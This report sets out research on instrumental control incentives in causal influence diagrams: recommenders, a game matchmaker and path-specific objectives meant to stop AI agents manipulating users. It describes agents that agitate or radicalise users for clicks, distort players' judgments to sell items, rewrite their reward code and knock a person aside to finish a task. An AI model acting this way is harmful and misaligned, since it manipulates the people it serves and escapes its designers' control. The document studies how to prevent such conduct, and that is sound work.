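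Optimality alone doesn't determine which policy the agent will follow. Ward and colleagues faced a similar problem in inferring an agent's intentions from its behaviour. They guarantee an outcome in advance and see whether the agent changes its policy. An agent might keep its old policy if another were now equally good, so their proof assumes that the agent departs from a baseline policy only for strictly higher utility. A designer could make a similar assumption here, with matching as the baseline. The missing incentive would then rule out the addictive policy, but training would have to produce an agent that breaks ties this way.

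Exact ties are probably rare, but the example also shows how sensitive an absence calculated from numbers is to their exact values. If addictive content earned 1.001, showing it would be the only optimal policy and the incentive would be present. If matching earned 1.001 instead, no optimal policy would use craving. A designer who estimated both at 1 would miss this difference.

The incentive can also be absent when every optimal policy changes X and X affects the utility of every user. In an invented example, apolitical posts keep users calm, and calm users click 5 times. Political posts agitate everybody, which makes half of users click 10 times and the other half stop clicking. The political posts also come with a poll, which every user clicks once whatever their mood.

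Political posts therefore get 11 clicks from half of users and 1 from the rest, an average of 6. Apolitical posts average 5, so the only optimal policy is to show political posts. If users saw political posts but had the mood that apolitical posts produce, each would click 6 times. The average would still be 6, so there is no instrumental control incentive on mood, even though the recommender agitates every user and so changes each user's clicks by 5.

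The missing incentive can appear if the recommender learns more about its users. Suppose it could see in advance which users click more when agitated. It would show them political posts and get 11 clicks, and show the others apolitical posts and get 5. The incentive would then be present in both decision contexts, because the first group's clicks would fall from 11 to 6 if those users were calm, and the second group's would fall from 5 to 0 if those users were agitated. New information cannot have this effect when the diagram lacks the path. It only adds arrows into the decision, and a directed path that starts at the decision never returns to it, so the new arrows cannot be part of such a path.

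The result also depends on how the designers turn clicks into utility. Suppose the recommender still can't tell the users apart, but its utility is the square root of each user's clicks, so additional clicks count for less. Political posts now give an average utility of 2.16 and apolitical posts 2.24, so the recommender shows apolitical posts. Its average utility would fall to 1.58 if those users were agitated, so mood has an instrumental control incentive. Here the incentive gives the recommender a reason to keep people calm, whereas the version without the incentive agitated everybody.

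Finally, testing variables one at a time can miss an effect that works through several of them. Suppose a recommender's posts make a user both anxious and angry, and either emotion is enough to keep them scrolling. Removing only one emotion would not stop the scrolling, so neither has an instrumental control incentive, even though the recommender succeeds only by upsetting people. Carey's 2024 thesis applies the definition to sets of variables, and under that version the pair does have the incentive. The graphical test also admits an incentive on each emotion, because each lies on a path from posts to scrolling.

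### Unable to change it, or indifferent to it

Even a missing path can mean two very different things for the variable a designer wants to protect.

If no causal path leads from the decision to X, the agent cannot change X, so X takes the same value under every policy, however capable the agent is. Temperament in the earlier recommender is an example, because no post in the model affects it. The agent may still react to X, and it may benefit if somebody else changes X.

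If X cannot affect the agent's utility, the agent is indifferent to X. Everitt and colleagues aimed for this indifference when they redesigned their recommender in 2021. They proposed rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. The posts still influence the user's opinions, but the changed opinions no longer affect the reward. To keep the effects of earlier posts on opinions out of the prediction, they suggested training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own.

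The three-node recommender shows how this could help. If the only users agitated before seeing any posts are the 20% who are always agitated, the predicted averages are 4.0 clicks for political posts and 4.2 for apolitical ones, as calculated earlier. The redesigned recommender therefore shows apolitical posts, and 20% of users end up agitated instead of 70%.

But that improvement is not what the missing path guarantees. X may change in any way at all. The guarantee is that the set of optimal policies stays the same however the decision affects X. The proof, worked out here, takes only a few lines:

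1. Take a model in which X has no directed path to a utility node. Make a second model by replacing X's function with any other, including one that depends on D in a new way, as long as the graph still has no loops.
2. Fix a policy and a setting $\varepsilon$. The utility depends only on its ancestors and the exogenous variables. X is not an ancestor of the utility in either model, so $U(\varepsilon)$ is the same in both.
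3. Averaging over the settings, each policy has the same expected utility in both models. The same policies therefore come out on top.

This predicts that, unless there is a tie, the redesigned recommender would show the same posts whether political posts enraged everybody, calmed everybody or had no effect on anybody's mood. In contrast, if political posts stopped changing opinions, they would get the original recommender only 4.0 clicks instead of 6.5, and it would switch to apolitical posts for 4.2. Everitt and colleagues mention a related test from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which is whether the agent would act differently if its decision did not influence the variable.

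The prediction is about the posts, not the users. Suppose calm users gave political posts 3.5 clicks instead of 3. The predicted average for political posts would rise to 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 4.4, and the redesigned recommender would show them to everyone. It would agitate the same 70% of users as the original recommender, even though it would still have no incentive to do so.

Some designs combine inability and indifference, such as the counterfactual oracle, which Everitt and colleagues list among the methods that remove instrumental control incentives. When the coin lands tails, nobody reads the oracle's answer, so the oracle cannot affect the market. When it lands heads, the answer can still harm the market, but the oracle is indifferent to that effect because its reward is always zero.

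### What an indifferent agent will do

Suppose a delivery robot gets a utility of 1.01 for a route across a flower bed and 1.00 for a route around it, because the shortcut saves a little time. The flowers have no effect on its utility, so an optimal robot drives across them. It would do the same if they were the last of their species, because the absence of an instrumental control incentive on the flowers doesn't limit the damage the robot will do to them for an extra 0.01.

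An indifferent agent won't give up any utility to protect X or to change it. If the route around the flower bed earned 1.01 and the shortcut through it earned 1.00, the robot would leave the flowers alone, but only because they were not on its way. If both routes earned 1.00, it could take either.

The second part of that guarantee can still be valuable, because some kinds of manipulation require an agent to give up utility at first. Imagine a recommender that can show dull but radicalising posts for a week, losing 6 clicks per user, and then gain 10 extra clicks per user once they are radicalised. An optimal recommender with actual clicks as its utility would do this for the net gain of 4 clicks. The redesigned recommender would lose the 6 predicted clicks and gain nothing later, because its reward depends on the users' original opinions. It would have no reason to sacrifice predicted clicks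 to radicalise anyone, although it might still radicalise people with posts that were popular anyway. An objection raised the same year concerns cases in which the harmful posts and the popular posts are largely the same.

Ward and colleagues use the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. On their first, informal definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. If Bob could get the insurance money without a fire, he would no longer want one, so he intends to collect the money. If the car were going to be destroyed without a fire, he would still want to burn the garage, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

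They prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome of X only if the diagram has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node, which is the same test as for an instrumental control incentive. A missing path therefore rules out intentional damage to X in this sense, but not unintended damage such as the loss of Alice's car. Everitt and colleagues had made the same point in 2021, noting that every optimal policy might affect a variable in a particular way even if there is no instrumental control incentive on it. The impact incentives that Carey defined in 2024 cover such effects.

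## 2021: the objection that influence does not need an incentive

In 2020, Carey and colleagues redesigned the recommender so that it was rewarded for the clicks predicted from users' original opinions. They changed the reward because designers can do little to stop posts from influencing opinions.

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, wrote the calculation out in order to criticise it. Let $O_0$ be a user's original opinion, $O$ the opinion after seeing the posts, $U$ the actual clicks and $U^c$ the predicted clicks that serve as the reward. The algorithm first learns from ordinary data how many clicks each kind of post gets from people with each opinion. It then looks up the original opinion where the influenced one would normally go:

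$$\Pr(U^c = u \mid D = d, O_0 = o) \;:=\; \Pr(U = u \mid D = d, O = o)$$

For a user who starts out calm, the algorithm therefore predicts that political posts will get as many clicks as they get from people who are calm when they click. In the three-node recommender, that number is 3. It comes entirely from the 30% of users who are always calm, because nobody else is still calm after seeing political posts. The algorithm applies it to all of the 80% of users who start out calm, including the impressionable ones.

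Armstrong and Gorman argued that this substitution can leave the agent doing exactly what it did before.

### A game in which the repair works

Their example is an algorithm that chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game, and they cite a patent for its matching method. The algorithm matches a beginner with a stronger player who carries an expensive item. The beginner loses, decides that the item made the difference, and buys it.

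The decision D is the choice of opponent, and the utility is what the player spends. R is the player's ranking of the items after the match, and $R_0$ is the ranking before it. The repair predicts purchases from $R_0$ instead of R, with everything else unchanged. Armstrong and Gorman pointed out that this last phrase has no definite meaning until somebody lists what "everything else" includes, just as a partial derivative has no meaning until one knows which other variables stay constant. They therefore added K, the knowledge of the game that the player picks up during the match. The arrows are:

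- original ranking → ranking → purchases
- opponent → ranking
- opponent → knowledge → purchases

In the first version of the game, the shop sells a useless wooden spoon, a longsword and a "Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword Of Doom". The player knows at the start that the two swords are equally good, but the flaming one has more sparkles and costs 10 dollars, while the longsword costs 2 (the prices are invented). An opponent with either sword teaches the player that swords are useful, but only an opponent with the flaming sword convinces the player that it is the better weapon.

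| Opponent's weapon | Knowledge, K | Ranking, R | Actual spending | Predicted spending with $R_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Swords are useful | Swords equal | 2 | 2 |
| Flaming sword | Swords are useful | Flaming sword better | 10 | 2 |

An algorithm rewarded for actual spending picks the opponent with the flaming sword. The repaired algorithm gains nothing by picking this opponent, because a player who still thought the swords equal would buy the cheaper one. But it loses nothing either, so this opponent remains one of its optimal choices. Armstrong and Gorman acknowledge in a footnote that repairs of this kind often permit bad policies and remove only part of the incentive towards them.

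The prediction in the bottom row requires knowing what players buy when they have learned that swords are useful but still consider the two equal. The algorithm has plenty of data on this, because everyone who faced the longsword is such a player.

### The same game with a mace

Suppose the game has an equally flashy mace instead of the flaming sword. The mace is as good as the longsword, but players use it differently. A beginner who loses to a mace starts learning how to fight with one, so the choice of opponent now changes K as well as R.

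| Opponent's weapon | Knowledge, K | Ranking, R | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword skills | Weapons equal | 2 |
| Mace | Mace skills | Mace better | 10 |
| Mace | Mace skills | Weapons equal | Never observed |

The repair depends on the last row, which no player ever produces. Two rules fit the first two rows perfectly. The first rule, that players buy the mace when they rank it higher, puts 2 in the empty cell. The second, that players buy whichever weapon they have learned to use, puts 10 there. An algorithm that has learned the second rule will match everyone with the mace, as it would have without the repair. More data of the same kind won't help, because it would only repeat the first two rows.

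Armstrong and Gorman traced the problem to mutual information, which measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If the algorithm tries both opponents equally often, the mutual information between K and R is zero in the sword game, where K never varies. In the mace game it is one bit, which is all the uncertainty about R, because a player's ranking can be inferred exactly from their skills. K can then replace R in every prediction. Armstrong and Gorman expected such overlap to be common, since knowledge and ranking both partly reflect what the player thinks of swords and maces.

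The danger is wider than the example suggests, because the decision can act as a proxy for the variable the designer wants to protect. In the formula above, the algorithm predicts clicks from the posts as well as the opinion. A matchmaker built the same way would take the opponent's weapon as an input, and the weapon indicates what the player believes, since nobody who meets the flaming sword still thinks the swords are equal. The sword game example works only because its diagram has no direct arrow from opponent to purchases, so the algorithm can ignore the weapon once K and R are given.

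The recommender has the same weakness. If the 30% of users who are always calm were impressionable instead, every user would be agitated after political posts, and no data would support the figure of 3 clicks. A rule that political posts get 8 clicks from anybody would fit the data just as well. With that rule, the repaired recommender would predict 8 clicks for political posts and 4.2 for apolitical ones, and would agitate every user.

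### Learning from unusual people

Real data usually contain a few exceptions, so the missing row may not be empty. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who loses to the mace without noticing how powerful anybody's weapon is, and then buys the mace because it looks good. The artist's ranking has not changed, so this purchase is evidence about the row that the repair needs.

Invented numbers illustrate how much such people could matter. Out of 10,000 players matched with the mace, 9,990 come to overrate it and 10 do not. Of those 10, eight are artists who buy the mace for its looks, and two buy the longsword. The predicted spending for a player with mace skills and the original ranking is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 dollars, compared with 2 dollars after a match against the longsword. Because the eight artists raise the prediction for the mace, the repaired algorithm matches everybody with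 it, and 99.9% of players end up with a distorted ranking.

Unlike the empty row, this failure arises because artists keep their original ranking for a reason that also affects what they buy. A trait that influences both R and purchases needs its own node in the diagram. If the designers add that node and record who is an artist, they can exclude artists from the estimate, but that leaves two of the 10,000 players.

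Armstrong and Gorman also argued that the repair will usually either fail to stop the manipulation or make the algorithm's behaviour unpredictable. Without access to the rankings, the algorithm will pick up a correlation between high spending and whatever players learn from a manipulative match. Giving it the rankings and making it hold them at their original values could remove the whole correlation in a specially designed case, but in general there is no reason why this should do more than weaken it. They gave no theorem or experiment to support "usually", and the two versions of the game show only that both outcomes are possible.

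Carey and colleagues gave a similar warning when they proposed the repair. They wrote that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it, because an incentive to control the proxy may produce the same decisions. In the mace game, this caveat becomes a counterexample to their own design.

### The replies

In the comments below the post, the researchers who proposed the repair agreed that an agent with no control incentive on X may still change X as a side effect of pursuing its real objective. They added that this is especially likely when X and the utility are statistically dependent. The repaired recommender is such a case, because its posts influence both the users' opinions and the predicted clicks. Opinion and reward are therefore d-connected through their common cause, although no directed path leads from one to the other.

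They say the concept captures an agent's instrumental goals, meaning that controlling X can be a means to utility only if the diagram admits the incentive. They renamed it "instrumental control incentive" in the then-forthcoming version of their paper to distinguish it from control as a side effect.

Gorman liked the new name, but Armstrong thought the danger was greater than a side effect. He replied that when there is mutual information, the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating X, so the repair does not work. The team conceded that there might be "some interesting subtleties", and the exchange ended. A year later, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt accepted in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) that an agent might systematically influence a variable without any incentive to do so, and treated this as a reason to require a further condition,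 stability.

Koen Holtman, who had recently published similar designs for agents that make many decisions, proposed a different change, which was to say that cutting a path "suppresses" an incentive, because "removes" suggests that nothing is left. In his terms, the cut eliminates a direct incentive, but indirect incentives may survive along other paths. The mace game has an indirect incentive, since the repaired matchmaker can still gain by changing what players know.

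Holtman also disputed how Armstrong and Gorman had drawn the game. He had three complaints:

- He could not tell whether the harm was supposed to be the pursuit of sales or the distortion of players' rankings. If it was the pursuit of sales, the discussion of correlation was unnecessary.
- The diagram left the dependence between knowledge and ranking implicit. He would have drawn an arrow between them.
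- By dropping the direct arrow from opponent to purchases, the diagram implied that an opponent could affect spending only through knowledge and ranking. That is plainly false, because an opponent who wins and steals all of the player's possessions will also bring in money when the player replaces them.

Addressing the second and third complaints improves the diagram but doesn't make the repair work. An arrow between K and R explains why the two go together, but it doesn't add any players who have one without the other. Restoring the direct arrow makes the problem worse because, as explained above, the opponent's weapon becomes another variable that can stand in for the ranking.

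Holtman proposed treating knowledge in the same way as ranking, by predicting purchases with both held at their original values. If theft is another channel, the designer can separate it out and hold it fixed too. Each step makes the algorithm less able to raise sales by any means, and Holtman observed that choosing opponents at random would be an easier way to reach the same end point. Random choice might be acceptable for a matchmaker, but a recommender that used it to avoid this objection would be of little use.

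### Cats and pandas

Holtman still thought the repair worth having, and gave an example of its benefits. A recommender picks five posts to show a user in turn. The link to each post appears at the bottom of the previous one, and the user either clicks it or leaves the site. A link to a cat post has a 50% chance of being clicked. The first link to a panda post has only a 40% chance, but anyone who clicks it changes their opinion of pandas and will click every panda link after that.

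Holtman did not calculate the average clicks per user, so the figures here are this report's own. Five cat posts get an average of 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ = 0.97 clicks. Five panda posts get 5 clicks from 40% of users and none from the rest, an average of 2.0. A recommender that maximises actual clicks therefore shows pandas.

The repaired recommender calculates as if people's opinions never changed, so it gives every panda link a 40% chance of being clicked. It predicts 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ = 0.66 clicks for pandas, and it shows cats. Holtman described this as a kind of myopia, in which the agent underinvests in changing people's opinions.

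The following extension, made here, changes one number. Let the first panda link have a 60% chance of a click instead of 40%.

| | Cats | Pandas, first link 40% | Pandas, first link 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual average clicks | 0.97 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Predicted clicks with original opinions | 0.97 | 0.66 | 1.38 |

The repaired recommender now shows pandas, and 60% of its users change their opinion of them. It has no instrumental control incentive on that opinion, but the users end up with the same opinions they would have had under a recommender that set out to change their minds.

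The repair's effect depends on how likely users are to click the first panda link. The recommender that maximises actual clicks starts with pandas whenever that probability is above about 19%, while the repaired one does so only above 50%. Between those two figures the repair protects users' opinions, and above 50% it makes no difference. Holtman described the extreme case, in which every available post changes opinions, so the recommender will change them however it calculates its reward.

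### Which failure refutes the repair

In both the panda example and the mace game, opinions change although there is no incentive to change them, but the two examples count against different claims. In the panda example, all the predictions are correct. A person who holds the original opinion clicks a panda link 60% of the time, and the designers could measure this by showing each user a single post, as Carey and colleagues had suggested. The recommender optimises the quantity its designers intended, and the change in opinion is a side effect. The example therefore limits what the repair guarantees but does not refute it.

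The repair was supposed to keep the algorithm's reward from including the extra money earned by distorting players' rankings, but in the mace game it fails to do this. If the algorithm has learned the wrong rule, its reward still includes that money, credited to mace skills. A designer who checked the repaired diagram for an incentive to control ranking would correctly find none, but the algorithm would still distort rankings for the same 10 dollars. So the objection refutes the claim that training on predictions made from original opinions is enough to stop manipulation.

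The graphical criterion still holds. One reader commented that the post's counterexample applies to the repair and not to the theorem. If the functions are known, the spending of a player with mace skills and the original ranking has a definite value, and the equality proved for a missing path holds. The problem is estimating that value from data.

Showing each user only one post avoids the problem in the panda example because the opinion changes after the first click. It would not help the matchmaker, since a single match distorts the ranking before the player has bought anything. Holtman also raised practical doubts about using the method for recommenders. It discards most of the available data, so the recommendations may be much worse. A single user's clicks are also too few to estimate that user's original opinions accurately, so real systems would have to pool users into interest groups.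 Pooling makes it hard to separate opinions users held before seeing the posts from opinions they formed because of them.

In April 2021, Armstrong narrowed the objection somewhat in *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow*. He explained that it had assumed an "evidential" counterfactual, in which the algorithm treats the original ranking as an observation and infers what sort of player would have that ranking after facing a mace, which leads to the artist. Under a causal counterfactual, the algorithm instead intervenes to restore the original ranking and predicts what an ordinary player would then buy.

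He argued that causal counterfactuals have problems of their own. For example, a journalist mentions at a trial that the defendant took part in a brawl, and the judge tells the jury to reason as if he had not. A juror who sets the brawl to "false" must find another explanation for the journalist's remark, such as a conspiracy to frame the defendant, which would make him innocent. The judge did not intend that inference. The problem arises because the juror has already observed a consequence of the brawl. The matchmaker avoids this problem because it chooses an opponent before the ranking has had any consequences.

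Armstrong also points out that a causal counterfactual depends on the direction of the arrows, and this does apply to the game. If learning to use a mace makes players rank it higher, restoring the original ranking leaves their mace skills in place, and the prediction depends on the row that nobody has observed. If a high ranking makes players practise with the mace, restoring the original ranking also undoes the practice, and the answer is 2 dollars. The data from the two matches fit both diagrams equally well.

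An experiment could settle the matter in this simple game. Straight after a match against the mace, the designers could tell a random sample of players that the two weapons are equally strong. If the players believed it, their purchases would fill the empty row, and artists would not dominate it because the sample was random. But Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can identify the effects their version of the repair needs only within one time step, so designers would have to take the longer-term effects from a model of how people's preferences change.

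## 2022: agents trained without the incentive, and the further need for stability

The original-opinions repair changed the reward of one kind of recommender. In 2022 Farquhar and colleagues generalized it into a training method for agents that make many decisions. Their method scores each action without counting anything the agent gains by changing a chosen part of its environment, so the trained agent has no instrumental control incentive on that part.

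### Delicate state and stability

Farquhar and colleagues call part of an environment a delicate state if it is both subtle, meaning designers would struggle to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action can easily damage it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Few people would want to write down which beliefs to reward, and a recommender that gains from certain beliefs may find ways to produce them.

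A state can be subtle for any of five reasons:

- Its values have no ethical ranking, or codifying one would be wrong, as with political views.
- A ranking exists, but the designers might describe it badly.
- The agent could disable the reward. For example, an agent that rewrites the code that computes its reward may also delete the penalty for rewriting it.
- The law forbids the reward. An agent paid to move a share price may be guilty of market manipulation.
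- The designers have divided responsibilities between systems, much as judges apply the law and leave its political consequences to others.

Removing an agent's incentive to control a delicate state prevents deliberate damage, but the agent is safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. In the paper's analogy, a state that is both delicate and stable is like a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots but will not open if someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet.

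Computer security has a similar distinction. If a program makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their files, they are unlikely to delete them by accident, but the phrase won't stop an attacker. A secret password would protect against both. The method suits a state that, like the files behind the typed phrase, is safe from accidents but not from an agent with a reason to attack it.

### Scoring an action on a default course

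Leaving beliefs out of the reward does not remove the incentive to change them, because beliefs affect things the reward includes, such as clicks. Farquhar and colleagues therefore divide the environment at each time step *t* into a delicate state $Z_t$ and a robust state $S_t$, which contains everything the agent may freely influence. The agent observes both, takes an action $A_t$ and receives a reward. Each part of the state can influence both parts at the next step, so an action can change the delicate state directly or indirectly through the robust state.

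A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate state. Calculating it takes three steps:

1. Choose a default action $\bar a$ and work out how the delicate state would develop after it. Call this course $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$.
2. Replace the default with the action *a* that needs a score, and let the robust state and the rewards respond. Wherever they depend on the delicate state, use $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ instead of the course that *a* would really produce.
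3. Add up the rewards.

The result is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy the agent expects to follow at later steps and $\varepsilon$ is a setting of the exogenous variables. This is a nested potential response, like the $U_{O_d}$ of the three-node recommender. Strictly, the objective is the difference between this total and what the default action would earn, but that second amount is the same for every *a*, so it cannot change which action scores best.

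The paper's main proposition is that an agent trained on this score has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state. To prove it, Farquhar and colleagues draw the diagram that matches the score. From the present step onwards, that diagram has no arrows into the delicate state from the actions or the robust state, so no directed path leads from the action to the delicate state, and the graphical criterion rules out the incentive. The arrows out of the delicate state remain, so the agent still takes people's beliefs into account when it chooses an action.

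But the agent is optimal for the modified diagram, and it acts in a world where the missing arrows still exist. If the modified diagram were accurate, the delicate state would be fully protected, because the agent could not change it. In the real world the agent is only indifferent to that state, like the redesigned recommender, and its actions may change it as much as before.

### Choosing the default

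Designers need an estimate of the default course, and the paper offers three.

| Estimate | Default course of the delicate state | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | The course it would take under a different policy that the designers trust | They can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | A forecast from the current state, using a fixed rule | They know how the state tends to change naturally |
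| Fixed state | No change from a recorded value, such as the initial one | They can record the state and expect it to change little |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two heuristics. All three remove the incentive, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on anything the action influences. If designers instead use the state's actual trajectory under the agent's own policy, this is ordinary training and the incentive remains.

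Although every valid default removes the incentive, different defaults can lead to different behaviour. The three-node recommender with its invented numbers illustrates this:

| Default posts | Users agitated on the default course | Score for political posts | Score for apolitical posts | Users agitated in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apolitical for everyone | 20% | 4.0 | 4.2 | 20% |
| Half political, half apolitical, at random | 45% | 5.25 | 4.45 | 70% |
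| Political for everyone | 70% | 6.5 | 4.7 | 70% |

None of these recommenders has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. The first shows apolitical posts, but the other two show political posts and agitate as many people as a recommender trained on actual clicks. The choice switches between political and apolitical posts when a quarter of users would be agitated on the default course. So a random default, which sounds neutral, does not protect the users in this example.

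The default course may also be undesirable in itself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that can show a man, Bob, conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer who wants more of them. If Bob is already a believer when the designers record his preferences, an assistant scored by those preferences will keep him one. If he stopped believing by chance, it would convert him back. Scoring the assistant by the preferences Bob would have developed without it avoids fixing him at his starting point, but doesn't reward the assistant for helping people develop better preferences than they would have formed alone.

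Several earlier proposals fit the same framework and differ mainly in their default. Everitt and colleagues' frozen model of a user's original preferences is a fixed state. So is the current reward function, when an agent optimises that version and therefore gains nothing by tampering with it. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues' decoupled approval (2020) gives the agent feedback on a different action from the one it took, which amounts to using the agent's own policy as a policy baseline. Other work from the same period based rewards on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. David Krueger and colleagues' context swapping moves each learning system to a new environment at every step, so that it seldom profits from users it has changed. It only weakens the incentive, because it reuses environments. In the oldest proposal, from 2016, Jessica Taylor suggested maximising a quantity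 while ignoring effects through one channel. *Human Control* (2023) classes her "causal indifference", a scheme for keeping agents from influencing a shutdown instruction, as a special case of a path-specific objective. Farquhar and colleagues say that all these methods also need stability, and that nobody had acknowledged this.

### Why experiments cannot supply the score

Even with a default in place, experiments on real people can generally identify a path-specific effect only within a single time step. For effects that span several steps, the score can require one variable to have two values at once.

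For example, a news site might show each new reader either a quiz or a story. Half of readers would come back the next day if shown the quiz, and half would if shown the story. Readers who come back acquire a taste for the site, and those who both come back and acquire the taste subscribe. The taste is the delicate state, and the story is the default. The score for the quiz is therefore the share of readers who would come back if shown the quiz and would acquire the taste if shown the story.

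If the same people come back either way, that share is 50%. If the quiz attracts exactly the people whom the story puts off, it is 0%. The designers cannot tell these cases apart by experiment, because each reader has only one first visit. In both cases, half of the readers shown the quiz come back and subscribe, and so do half of those shown the story.

The reader's return causes the problem because it affects subscriptions along two paths, one that the objective keeps and one, through taste, that it cuts. Farquhar and colleagues take the general rule from a 2005 theorem by Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl. They point out that the robust state at the next time step is normally a variable of this kind.

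If the designers assume that coming back after the quiz is independent of coming back after the story, the score is 25%. Without that assumption, they know only that it lies between 0% and 50%. In a simulation, they can calculate it exactly by running the default and the quiz with the same random numbers. A bad estimate makes the score inaccurate, but it does not bring back the incentive as long as the assumed course of the delicate state does not depend on the action.

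### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the simpler one, an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. If the agent takes the long route, the ice cream melts before it arrives. The short route is quicker, but a person is standing on it beside a river, and the agent can knock them into the water. The person's position is the delicate state.

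| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges first and then takes the short way, for a total reward of 10. The path-specific agent uses a fixed state, so while the person is on the path, it calculates as if they will stay there whatever it does. Barging therefore gains nothing in its calculation, so the agent takes the long way for a reward of 1.

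The agent still responds to the person's actual position. If the person is in the river for some other reason, the fixed state is "in the river", and the agent takes the short way. The experiment tested this with a version of the agent that had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes barged by accident. An "oracle" score, which the agents never saw, subtracts 11 for barging and represents what the designers really care about.

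| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average path-specific score | Average oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | Not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific, no random actions | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Takes the long way, unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The gap of about 0.53 between the last agent's reward and its oracle score implies that it knocked the person into the river in roughly one run in twenty. After such an accident, the short way gives an oracle score of 10 − 11 = −1, while the long way gives 1 − 11 = −10. An agent that never took advantage of the accident would therefore do worse by the designers' standard.

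A penalty for barging would have solved this problem more simply, as the paper acknowledges. The method is for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty. The test is also easy because barging is the only action that moves the person. Nothing the agent does for other reasons can push anyone into the river, so the state is stable and removing the incentive is enough.

### A recommender with unstable users

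The second test used a content-recommendation simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built for their experiments on hidden incentives. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step the simulation draws a sample of users, and a neural network picks an article type for each of them. The chance of a click depends on how interested that type of user is in that type of article, and each click earns a reward of 1.

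Users who click on a recommendation become more loyal, so they appear in the sample more often. Users also become slightly more interested in whatever topic they were just recommended, whether or not they clicked. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as the delicate state and loyalty as part of the robust state, because they considered it fair for a recommender to win loyalty by giving good service.

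Each network learned from clicks, and every ten steps the training procedure replaced the worst networks with copies of the best. Under ordinary training, the networks gradually encouraged predictable users to visit more often and to develop even more predictable tastes. The path-specific versions changed the score used to decide which networks to copy. They calculated it as if preferences had followed one of three default courses:

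- **Fixed state:** preferences stay as they were at the start.
- **Policy baseline:** preferences develop as they would under uniformly random recommendations.
- **State baseline:** each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step.

The experiments ran for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds and measured how far preferences moved from their starting point. All three versions slowed the drift compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy fell very little, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping also reduced drift at first, because it slowed learning. Later it made the networks more accurate, and preferences ended up drifting more.

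None of the versions stopped users' interests from drifting. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, because users became more interested in whatever it showed them. An accurate recommender causes more, even if it gains nothing from the drift, because it keeps showing people the topic they already like best. With ten topics, a perfectly accurate recommender would show a user's favourite every time, and so reinforce it about ten times as often as a random one.

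The result shows that removing the incentive is not always enough to protect preferences. It is weaker evidence of how much real preferences would drift, because the simulation's designers assumed that people grow fonder of whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues also could not calculate an oracle score here, since they did not claim to know how users' preferences should develop.

### Why stability is hard to prove

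One counterexample is enough to show that a state is unstable, and the random recommender provides one. Proving stability is much harder, and Farquhar and colleagues call it an open challenge. A delicate state is manipulable, which by definition means that some sequence of actions damages it. An agent with no interest in the state could still take those actions by chance, so no delicate state is stable against every possible behaviour. At most, one can claim that agents pursuing a particular task are unlikely to take those actions. How unlikely depends on the task, and the claim needs evidence.

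Stability is harder to achieve than the puzzle box makes it look, because an agent that maximises clicks does not act at random. It repeats whatever gets clicks, even if the most interesting posts also radicalise people. Farquhar and colleagues connect this case to Armstrong and Gorman's argument about mutual information, and leave such side effects to future work.

Sometimes an agent cannot get what it is rewarded for without changing a person's preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him to start, but once he is a poet, he will hate it. An assistant scored by the preferences Derek has now, or would keep if left alone, will push him into poetry and so change those preferences. The assistant gains nothing from this change, but it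 cannot make him a poet without causing it.

Designers could instead forbid any policy that changes how preferences develop. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examined, the only policy left was to do nothing.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that stability might be a reasonable assumption for two kinds of system. The first is a system that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward. The second is a system that already withstands competing pressures, such as people's political preferences, which advertisers and campaigners pull in many directions. Researchers have since collected evidence that bears on this second claim, about people.

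### Forecasting a shift before deployment

Before releasing a recommender, a designer would ideally know how it will change its users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose learning to predict this from records of past use. They train a neural network to infer a person's preferences from what they were offered and what they chose. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they simulate its next set of items, the person's choice and the resulting preferences, then add the choice to the person's history and repeat.

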